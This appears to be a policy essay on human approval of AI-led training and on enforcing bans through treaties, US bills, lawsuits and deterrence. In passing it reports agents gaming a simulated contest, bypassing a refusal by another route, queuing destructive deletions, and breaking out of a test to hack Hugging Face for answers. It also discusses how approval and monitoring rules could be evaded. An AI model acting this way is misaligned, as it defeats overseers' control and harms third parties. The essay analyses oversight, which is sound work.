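Human approval works as a check only if approvers are much less likely to pass unsafe runs than safe ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed runs are unsafe. If an approver passes 86% of the unsafe runs, as the testers did with dangerous commands, and 97% of the safe ones, about 9% of the approved runs are unsafe, barely less than the 10% of proposed runs. If another approver passes 20% of the unsafe runs and 90% of the safe ones, only 2.4% of the approved runs are unsafe.

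A written safety argument gives the approver specific claims to challenge. Alder's developer might claim that Alder's grades are reliable because people agreed with 98% of a sample of 500. The approver can then ask who chose the sample and whether it included the hardest answers. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a team that estimates the risk at each checkpoint and a separate board that decides whether to proceed, because people who want a project to continue may underestimate its dangers.

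An argument depends on its facts, and a reviewer who sees only a company's own account of them can find flaws in the reasoning but is unlikely to notice that a damaging test result is missing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed Anthropic's case about misaligned models using only the company's internal report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

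The developer should commit to its tests and passing scores before it sees any results. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer runs five unrelated tests and presents only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 67% (1 − 0.8^5). A fixed list of tests prevents this, but it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, so approvers also need the right to add tests.

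Nobody is going to repeat a training run of 10^26 operations to check it, but a separate team can repeat the small experiments that the design depends on. AI may make this much cheaper. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic. But rerunning the same code repeats any mistakes in it, so the team should write its own versions of the most important tests.

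Good evidence doesn't help if the person who has it is afraid to act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for dissent in which a representative speaks for an anonymous objector and the project must resolve the objection, not just record it. The developer can also check whether its approvers refuse when they should. Fifty approvals in a row would not settle this, because all fifty runs may have been safe. Occasionally submitting a deliberately flawed proposal, like the planted command in Anthropic's experiment, would help show whether approvers catch problems.

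A refusal also has to cover the purpose of an action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent continue by another route and was unsure whether it still respected the limit. If the committee refuses Birch's main run, the refusal should cover any training of Birch, whatever command would start it, until the committee reconsiders.

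A waiting period gives people time for slow tests and second thoughts, but it helps only if they use it. Anthropic chose 14 days for its own experiment with waiting. In that time, 50 full-time reviewers can work 4,000 hours, the amount in the table for one large run, while a committee of three can work 240.

### AI systems that help the reviewer

People cannot approve every action of thousands of agents as it happens. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference, and one found a way to get credit for worthless proofs. Others copied the trick and some reported it, but the contest collapsed within about half an hour, before any person had read the complaints. Automated checks can act in time. At Anthropic, Claude once queued deletions that would have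 wiped out training jobs on hundreds of chips, and an automated check flagged them before they ran.

The difficulty is that Alder would be checking its own work. Tessl reports that when Anthropic launched its code reviewer, one developer asked, "Why didn't the AI write the correct code in the first place?" Review can still help, because finding a mistake is often easier than avoiding it, and people find mistakes in their own work when they reread it. But it won't help if the reviewer has the same fault that caused the mistake.

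AI review can fail for simpler reasons too. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third fixed the problems. The average score on a set of programming tasks did not change significantly. The reviewer found real faults, but a weaker fixer sometimes made changes beyond those in the review and broke correct code.

A human reviewer does not necessarily catch what an automated check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

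A developer can reduce the circularity by using a reviewer from an unrelated family of models and testing it on faults planted by outsiders. Apollo Research did something similar with Anthropic's automated check. Apollo supplied simulated attacks, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. However, planted faults can only resemble known dangers. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

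The best way to handle the number of decisions is to have people approve only some of them. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board decide only on training large models at new levels of compute and on using models for certain kinds of research inside the project. A few dozen decisions a year would leave time to meet all the conditions above. But if Alder prepares the evidence for those decisions, even a thorough review of its summary could miss a problem. Reviewers would have to choose some of the claims themselves and trace them back to the raw logs.

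They would also have to choose which smaller changes to read, and size is a poor guide. Anthropic describes a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service. It is safer to choose by what a change affects, and to have people read every change to Birch's graders, training goals or monitoring. If one change in 200 affects these, there would be 30,000 to read a year even at thirty times the present speed. At 24 minutes each, they would take 12,000 hours, leaving the original 50 reviewers 68,000 hours for the large runs and new generations.

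## How a prohibition would be enforced

Without enforcement, a rule requiring human approval constrains only the developers who ask for it. Suppose the law forbids an AI system to start a large training run without human approval, and a system starts its successor's main run without asking anyone. The law makes a difference only if four conditions are met. Someone must have a legal duty that the run breaches, someone outside the company must find out, an authority must have the power to stop the run, and the penalty must be large enough to deter other developers.

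A draft treaty, two bills in the US Congress and a lawsuit in California, all from 2025 and 2026, provide for these steps in different ways. None was in force in early December 2026. Some would restrict AI-led training itself, while others would apply only to what it may produce, such as a superintelligence or a model that people can no longer control.

### A treaty that counts operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the four proposals. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Under it, a coalition of states led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence until people know how to build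 it safely, which could take decades.

The requirements in Article IV depend on the size of a training run. Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must open its code and data to review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10^24, training is illegal. For further training of existing models, the limit is 10^23.

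Birch's main run of 10^26 operations would be a hundred times the limit, whether Alder or an engineer started it. Alder's forty overnight experiments are harder to classify. None would need approval by itself, but together they exceed 10^22 operations. The draft's definition of a training run includes large searches over a model's settings, so an inspector could treat the whole night's work as one run that needed approval.

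A limit on the size of training runs would weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 operations could match one of today's 10^26 runs after a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). Article VIII therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which states may not fund, host, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

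Article VIII applies to Alder's work on Birch because it restricts the research regardless of who or what does it. But it covers a new method only if the method raises capabilities "significantly" or cuts the necessary computation "dramatically", and Alder's rewrite of the training code might not qualify because it saves only a fifth. Five such savings in a row would cut the computation by two-thirds (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67), about as much as a year of progress at the historical rate.

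The technical body would also keep track of the chips. States would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would help show what the chips there were being used for. The body could order a pause if a monitored run produced worrying abilities, and its director could change a threshold for thirty days without waiting for anyone's agreement.

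The director answers to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, including when it approves a surprise inspection of a suspected site. Once it agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But as the draft stands, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The same rule would presumably apply to a finding that either of them had broken the treaty. After such a finding, the Council could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions.

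The draft therefore has to rely on other means against the two leading powers, each of which would use its own intelligence services to watch the other. Article XII would let any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The other members would agree not to retaliate. Each state would set its own penalties for individual researchers.

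The draft would cover AI-led training itself, but its checks on research are designed for human researchers. Under Article IX, officials would interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. With so few people to monitor, the plan looks feasible as long as people do the research. The draft's notes acknowledge that it is much harder to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous research than to verify that nobody is training a new one. That seemed tolerable in August 2025, because it was not obvious that models could contribute much. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development.

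### Two bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 with a broader duty and much harsher penalties. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, according to a short summary titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Including AI that only matches human performance sets the bar well below the usual meaning of superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Brockman was right, the ban could cover a product already on sale.

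The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke or tried to get round the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as legal action that dissolves a company and cancels its charter.

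The permanent ban applies only to systems that meet the definition, however they are built. Alder could train Birch, and Birch could train Cedar, as long as none of them met it. The pause would stop that work for a while, whether people or AI systems were doing it, but whether it could resume afterwards would depend on rules that the agency had yet to write.

Destroying the company may also be too severe a penalty to work well. If the developer found that Birch unexpectedly met the definition, it should tell the agency at once, but doing so could end the company and send its managers to prison. Competition authorities address a similar problem by reducing or waiving penalties for the first member of a cartel to confess. A comparable rule here would give developers a reason to report a mistake early.

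Early accounts differed on whether the bill had been introduced. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios noted that the full text was not yet public, but MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it that day. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will have to start again in the next Congress.

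Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary, order a company to slow down or shut down a model. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the possible triggers include a model that hides its abilities or evades shutdown, conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, and a loss of control. The bill would generally cover models developed with at least $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology.

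Companies would have to build in advance a way to stop their models, report certain incidents, and keep model weights and activity records for investigators. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency shutdown order. Twenty-five days of fines at the higher rate would cost a company just above the revenue threshold about a year's revenue. The same fines would hurt the leading developers much less. Disobeying an order for 60 days would cost up to $1.2 billion, under 2% of the roughly $64 billion Anthropic hoped to raise in its November share sale.

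The bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Axios reports that the agents searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to their assignment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a later lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. Sanders's office puts the number above 1,000. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

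A kill switch would have done little good in those two and a half days, because no official can order a halt to an attack that the company has not noticed. The duties to report incidents and preserve records would have been more useful, though only after the attack. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

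The Kill Switch Act would mostly not reach AI-led training. If Alder, an AI system, started training its successor, Birch, against instructions, the secretary could call that a loss of control and order a halt. But if the developer had told Alder to start runs whenever it saw fit, the secretary would have no grounds to act under the bill until someone got hurt or Birch resisted shutdown. The bill also has a revenue threshold, so a company that kept its best models for its own research and sold little could let them build successors without being covered.

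### Asking a court to stop the research

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They have no statute on self-improving AI to enforce, so they have to base their case on older law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits also argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort of a whole community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement among five practices the complaint calls unlawful.

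According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits ask the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. They also ask it to bar the companies from using AI systems to "autonomously conduct or direct" research on more capable ones. The other three instruments have no rule aimed specifically at research done by AI.

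An order against autonomous research would apply directly to Alder's work, but the developer could argue that the work was not autonomous because an employee chose the goals. The proposed freeze on capabilities avoids that argument because Birch would be illegal if it were more capable than Alder, however the developer had built it. To enforce the freeze, the judge would need a way to measure "more capable" and a record of the companies' best systems on 12 November, including unreleased ones.

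The nonprofits must also first show that they have lost money or property, which the statute requires of private plaintiffs. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with harms from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a loss of that kind in a 2023 case about a health insurer, so the claim is plausible. The nonprofits may find it harder to persuade a judge to freeze five companies' work largely because of what their future models might do. The incidents of 2026 help here, because the nonprofits can point to break-ins that have already happened.

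If the plaintiffs won an injunction, a judge could hold a company that disobeyed it in contempt of court, impose fines and, in serious cases, jail the people responsible. The plaintiffs could also demand internal documents during the case, and the judge could appoint someone to monitor compliance. But the injunction would bind only the five defendants, so other developers could carry on. By mid-November no court had ruled on the complaint.

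State governments are asking for similar orders against OpenAI. Eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). According to Claims Journal, they want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody can ensure that at present, so such an order would be a ban until someone could. Florida has asked for new OpenAI models to be barred unless there is outside oversight. California's own suit, reported by Scripps News on 17 November (*California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), also treats the company's conduct as a nuisance. An attorney general doesn't have to show lost money, so these suits are easier to bring than the nonprofits' suit.

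| Instrument | Duty | How a breach comes to light | Who can halt the work | Penalty | Does it reach AI-led training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | No run above 10^24 operations; no prohibited research | Chip monitoring, interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Technical body; member states | Sanctions, loss of chips, possibly military strikes; national penalties for individuals | Yes, along with training led by people |
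| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence; a pause on advanced AI | Monitoring by a new agency | The new agency | Dissolution; up to 20 years in prison | During the pause; afterwards only some results |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Be able to stop a model; report incidents; obey orders | Mostly the company's own reports | Secretary of Homeland Security | Up to $20 million a day | Only if a danger sign appears |
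| Nonprofit lawsuit | No more capable systems; no autonomous AI research | Court-ordered disclosure, perhaps a monitor | The court | Contempt of court | Yes, but only at five developers |

### Whether anyone could catch a breach

The most common practical objection to all such bans is that nobody could enforce them. This objection combines several difficulties, and some have better answers than others.

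Alder's work on Birch is software running inside a company, so satellites can't observe it directly. The best way to detect it is to look for the hardware, because a frontier training run still needs a great many chips in very few places. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s need two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 12,000 of them to finish in 100 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

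A main training run would be hard to hide today, but hiding one will get easier. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the same result will need only about 444 chips in three years (12,000 / 27). Small experiments can already go undetected. Sixteen H100s, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could finish all forty of Alder's overnight experiments in about a month. A ban that relied on finding chips would stop Alder from training Birch, but Alder could still use small experiments to work out how to train it.

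Finding a developer's chips doesn't reveal whether they are training a model, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could check the connections between chips, since with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. A site with slow cables can serve customers but can hardly train a large model. Inspectors could also require logs of every job and rerun some of them to see whether the results match. For example, if the developer declared that a thousand chips spent Tuesday answering customers, inspectors could rerun part of that day's work.

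These checks are better at detecting training than research. When Alder designs an experiment, it runs as a finished model, as it does when it helps a customer with a spreadsheet. The difference is in the text it produces, so someone would have to read the logs, or have another AI system read them, to tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect than other training because the model spends much of the run attempting problems, which resembles ordinary use. Better monitoring devices inside the chips might help, but Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take two to five years to develop.

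A rule requiring human approval is even easier to evade. The developer can name an employee as the approver but let Alder decide, and the log would still show a name and a time beside every run. The natural remedy is personal liability, which already applies to financial reporting. Since 2002, the heads of listed American companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A senior executive who risked the same penalty when certifying Birch would probably want to read more than a summary first.

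Logs could support such a prosecution by showing how long the approver spent and which results they opened. They can prove that someone approved a run in nine seconds without opening a file, but not that an approver who spent a week on it understood it. If Alder prepared the evidence, the approver could honestly say that it looked fine. Liability would therefore deter little beyond the crudest rubber-stamping. A limit on the size of a run is harder to evade in this way, because approval doesn't change whether a run uses 10^26 operations.

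The remaining difficulty is that enforcement would reduce everyone's freedom. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed feared that red lines would require unjustifiable surveillance. Parts of the draft treaty justify the worry, because a government that may question researchers and monitor where they work could misuse those powers against critics. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they think a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom. They also try to limit the monitoring by concentrating on large sites. But they acknowledge that if methods keep improving, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to matter, and they say it would be wrong to monitor those. That is their main reason for restricting research, which in turn requires officials to monitor researchers.

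Whistleblowers are a less intrusive source of information than surveillance. Under Article X of the draft, contracts that forbid employees to report violations would be void, governments would have to prevent retaliation, and people who reported their own country could get asylum for themselves and their families. If each of *n* people who know about a breach independently has a probability *q* of reporting it,

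chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 300 people know about a breach of the ban and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If the developer has replaced most of them with AI agents and only 30 people know, the chance drops to 26%. The real figures would differ because colleagues influence each other, but having fewer witnesses would still make a report less likely. AI-led research therefore weakens whistleblowing, which a ban on such research would especially depend on. Requiring that a minimum number of people, including some from outside the company, have full access to the logs would restore part of this safeguard.

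Governments could probably enforce a ban on very large unapproved training runs at known companies, at least for the next few years. A ban on AI-led research would be much harder to enforce. It would depend on the developer's own logs and on insiders willing to talk, and small experiments would often escape notice. The ban would still slow down a developer that wanted to obey the law, but one determined to cheat could do a lot of the work before anyone found out.

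### Deterrence between states

All of this assumes a government that wants to enforce the ban. If the violator is a government, or a company it protects, fines and prison sentences are useless, and other states have to decide whether to act. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed one answer, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to gaining control of the world through AI, or to losing control of its AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference with training runs, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant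 to deter states from attempting such projects.

The proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't need a treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states already have the means and the motive for such sabotage, and that the task is to make the arrangement stable. They say governments should make clear what would provoke them and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The draft treaty's Protective Actions rest on a similar threat, but its members have agreed beforehand on what is forbidden and when an attack has to stop.

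Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, doubt that threatening sabotage is comparable to threatening nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state planning sabotage has to act before the damage is done, on a guess about how far a rival's software has advanced. If it guesses wrong, it either attacks a harmless project or acts too late. Fear of sabotage may also lead a government to hide its data centres, scatter them or hurry to finish first.

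Sabotage may also achieve less than its planners hope. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack, which wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, as a precedent for stopping a dangerous programme. But three years later Iran had far more centrifuges than before the attack. A model's weights are easier to protect than a centrifuge hall, because a developer can keep copies in several places. Destroying the chips would delay a rival longer, since chips are expensive and few factories make them. It would also be an act of war, and unlike Iran, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons.

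The threat is most credible against a huge, well-known data centre. It is much less credible against AI-led research itself, because a satellite can show that a rival has a hundred thousand chips but not whether people or AI agents are choosing the experiments. A government that wanted to deter only the automation of research would have to risk a war when the evidence was in logs it had probably never seen.

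## The objection that restrictions hand the lead to rivals

A government can enforce rules on its own developers much more easily than on foreign ones, so critics object that a limit on AI-led research would mainly slow down the developers who obey it. Suppose a law requires people to make the research decisions that Alder now makes. Alder's developer obeys and slows down. A rival that is abroad, or willing to cheat, lets its own model choose experiments day and night, and within months it has the better model. It uses that model to build the next one, so its lead keeps growing. An AI system has still built its successor, and the lead has gone to a developer that worried less about the danger.

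Alder's developer would lose influence as well as customers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that a careful company can improve the whole industry by example. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A country that fell behind could face a rival with far better cyberweapons and have no easy way to catch up.

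### How long a lead lasts

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly a restricted developer would fall behind. Let *L* be its lead, measured in months of work at the rival's pace, and let *r* be its own pace as a fraction of the rival's. Each month the rival closes the gap by 1 − *r* months of work, so

time until the rival catches up = *L* / (1 − *r*)

If the leader slows to half its rival's pace, a three-month lead lasts 3 / 0.5 = 6 months. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months in early December 2026.

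The cost of a restriction depends on how much it lowers *r*. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, puts the average time between new models at four months. If a generation takes 120 days and a rule adds a waiting period to each, the results look like this:

| Restriction on the leader | *r* | A three-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all work | 0 | 3 months |
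| No AI help with research, if that halves the pace | 0.50 | 6 months |
| 90-day wait per generation | 0.57 | 7 months |
| 60-day wait per generation | 0.67 | 9 months |
| 14-day wait per generation | 0.90 | 29 months |

Anthropic is trying the 14-day wait voluntarily, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table overstates how much waiting slows research because it assumes that all research stops during the wait, but the previous model can continue the work. A plausible guess is that giving up AI help altogether would halve the pace, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

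The formula assumes that both paces stay the same. If better agents let the rival work five times as fast as a developer without agents, the three-month lead lasts less than four months. The figures could also overstate how fast the lead shrinks, because a follower that progresses partly by copying the leader has less to copy when the leader slows down, and so slows down as well. A single pause does less damage than a permanent handicap because the loss stops growing once the pause ends. Anthropic's delay in pretraining, which will last at least six weeks, will shorten its lead by no more than the length of the delay.

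### A game with two developers

The formula gives what a developer loses by restraining its research, but the developer also has to guess what its rival will do. Suppose two equally strong developers share a market worth 10 points, and each chooses whether to restrain AI-led research or to race. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2.

Racing also risks a disaster that would hurt both developers. The expected harm to each, *x*, is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the damage. For simplicity, assume that *x* is the same whether one developer races or both do, since one uncontrolled system is enough to cause the disaster. The table lists the payoff to Alder's developer first and the payoff to its rival second.

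| Alder's developer | Rival | Small expected harm (*x* = 1) | Large expected harm (*x* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Races | Restrains | 7, 1 | 2, −4 |
| Restrains | Races | 1, 7 | −4, 2 |
| Races | Races | 4, 4 | −1, −1 |

Whatever the rival does, restraint costs Alder's developer 3 points of market share. It prevents the harm only if the rival holds back too. If Alder's developer thinks the rival will comply with probability *p*, restraint is the better choice when

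*p* × *x* > 3

When the expected harm is 1, this can never be true. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4 points each when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that was certain of its rival's restraint would still get 7 points by racing and only 5 by holding back.

When the expected harm is 6, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival complies is above 50%. At 80%, Alder's developer can expect 3.2 points from restraint and 1.4 from racing. At 30%, it can expect −1.3 from restraint and −0.1 from racing. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither developer gains by abandoning it alone, but mutual racing is stable for the same reason. The developers could settle into either one depending on what they believe about each other, so a false rumour of cheating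 could start a race that neither wants.

The more rivals there are, the harder it is to trust that all of them will comply. If five other developers each have an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five do is only 59% (0.9^5). With faster detection, much less trust is enough to make restraint worthwhile. If cheating takes a year to discover, the cheater may gain the full 3 points, but if the others notice within a month and respond in kind, the gain is closer to a quarter of a point.

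The developers also have to agree about the danger. A company that estimates the expected harm at 1 will race even if inspectors can prove that everyone else has stopped. Verification is therefore not enough, and developers also need evidence about the risk to reach that agreement.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would do

Both companies have made their caution depend on what rivals do. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that if there were systems to verify a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". The word "expect" makes this a prediction rather than a promise. The slowdown or pause also depends on verification systems that don't exist yet, though Anthropic did commit to researching them and to organising talks with governments and other developers. It said a credible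 pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but it didn't specify any of these in its own offer.

Although a single company could pause at once, Anthropic argued against doing so alone because it would mainly change who was in front and might let the least cautious developers catch up. It also said that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that the temptation to cheat is strong because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify such agreements, but added that the methods and trust behind them took decades to build.

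The company had already changed its own rules for these reasons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that in February it dropped its central commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". In the game, a developer that thinks *p* is close to zero reasons the same way.

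By the end of November Anthropic was nevertheless slowing down a little on its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the pretraining delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. But in the same essay Amodei describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build it first. That is hard to reconcile with the June offer. A company whose chief executive considers a pause undesirable might find reasons to doubt that its rivals had stopped, so the offer would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what evidence it would accept.

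OpenAI's provision works in the opposite direction, permitting but not requiring the company to lower its safeguards. Under section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another frontier developer releases a comparable system "without instituting comparable safeguards".

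OpenAI must still stay more protective than the rival, but this ties its minimum to the least careful developer. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI requires an 8. If a rival releases a comparable model with a score of 4, OpenAI could go down to 5 and still be the more protective of the two. A third developer with a similar clause could then do the same. OpenAI's own assessment of the overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but that test gets easier to pass as other developers' safeguards get weaker, because a dangerous model already on the market makes the next one seem to add little risk.

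The clause applies only if a rival releases something, so it is a poor fit for AI-led research. A developer that used an unreleased model to build successors would gain the advantage OpenAI fears without triggering it. OpenAI may drop the clause as it rewrites its safety rules, and the shared limits its leaders proposed in November would reduce the need for it.

### The United States, China and Britain

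Within one country, a law that punishes anyone who races can remove much of the uncertainty about what rivals will do. No authority can impose such a law on both the United States and China. Techzine calls Anthropic's idea of a pause untenable, partly because the Chinese developer DeepSeek could easily ignore a plea from Washington.

The American government mostly wants its companies to keep developing AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms that President Trump gave AI executives at the White House in late September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six companies signed a voluntary accord there covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A few days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The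 Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Yet in September, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. A hotline would help after an accident but wouldn't limit what either country builds.

Many American commentators also doubt that China would join a slowdown. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's June text. He thinks the American lead rests mainly on better access to computing power, which China is determined to match, and that Chinese interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce that lead. In a paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic similarly argues that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" and that export controls on chips help them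 do so.

Chinese leaders have spoken directly about loss of control. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty against superintelligence, collects their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that "AI is always under human control". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

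MIRI wants a treaty and chose the statements to show that one is possible. None of them commits China to delay a training run or admit an inspector. But Goldstein's suspicion is no better supported, because China's government could make the same speeches whether it feared losing control or only wanted to slow the Americans down. Washington could learn more by proposing something specific and verifiable, such as inspections of the largest data centres in both countries, and seeing whether Beijing agreed.

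Any US proposal would have to leave China with something to gain. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and a co-author, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The game supports this. Suppose mutual restraint freezes the present ranking, so that China gets 2 points instead of 5. With an expected harm of 6, China also gets 2 by racing while the United States holds back. It would gain nothing from restraint even if it trusted the United States completely, and would lose 3 points if the United States cheated.

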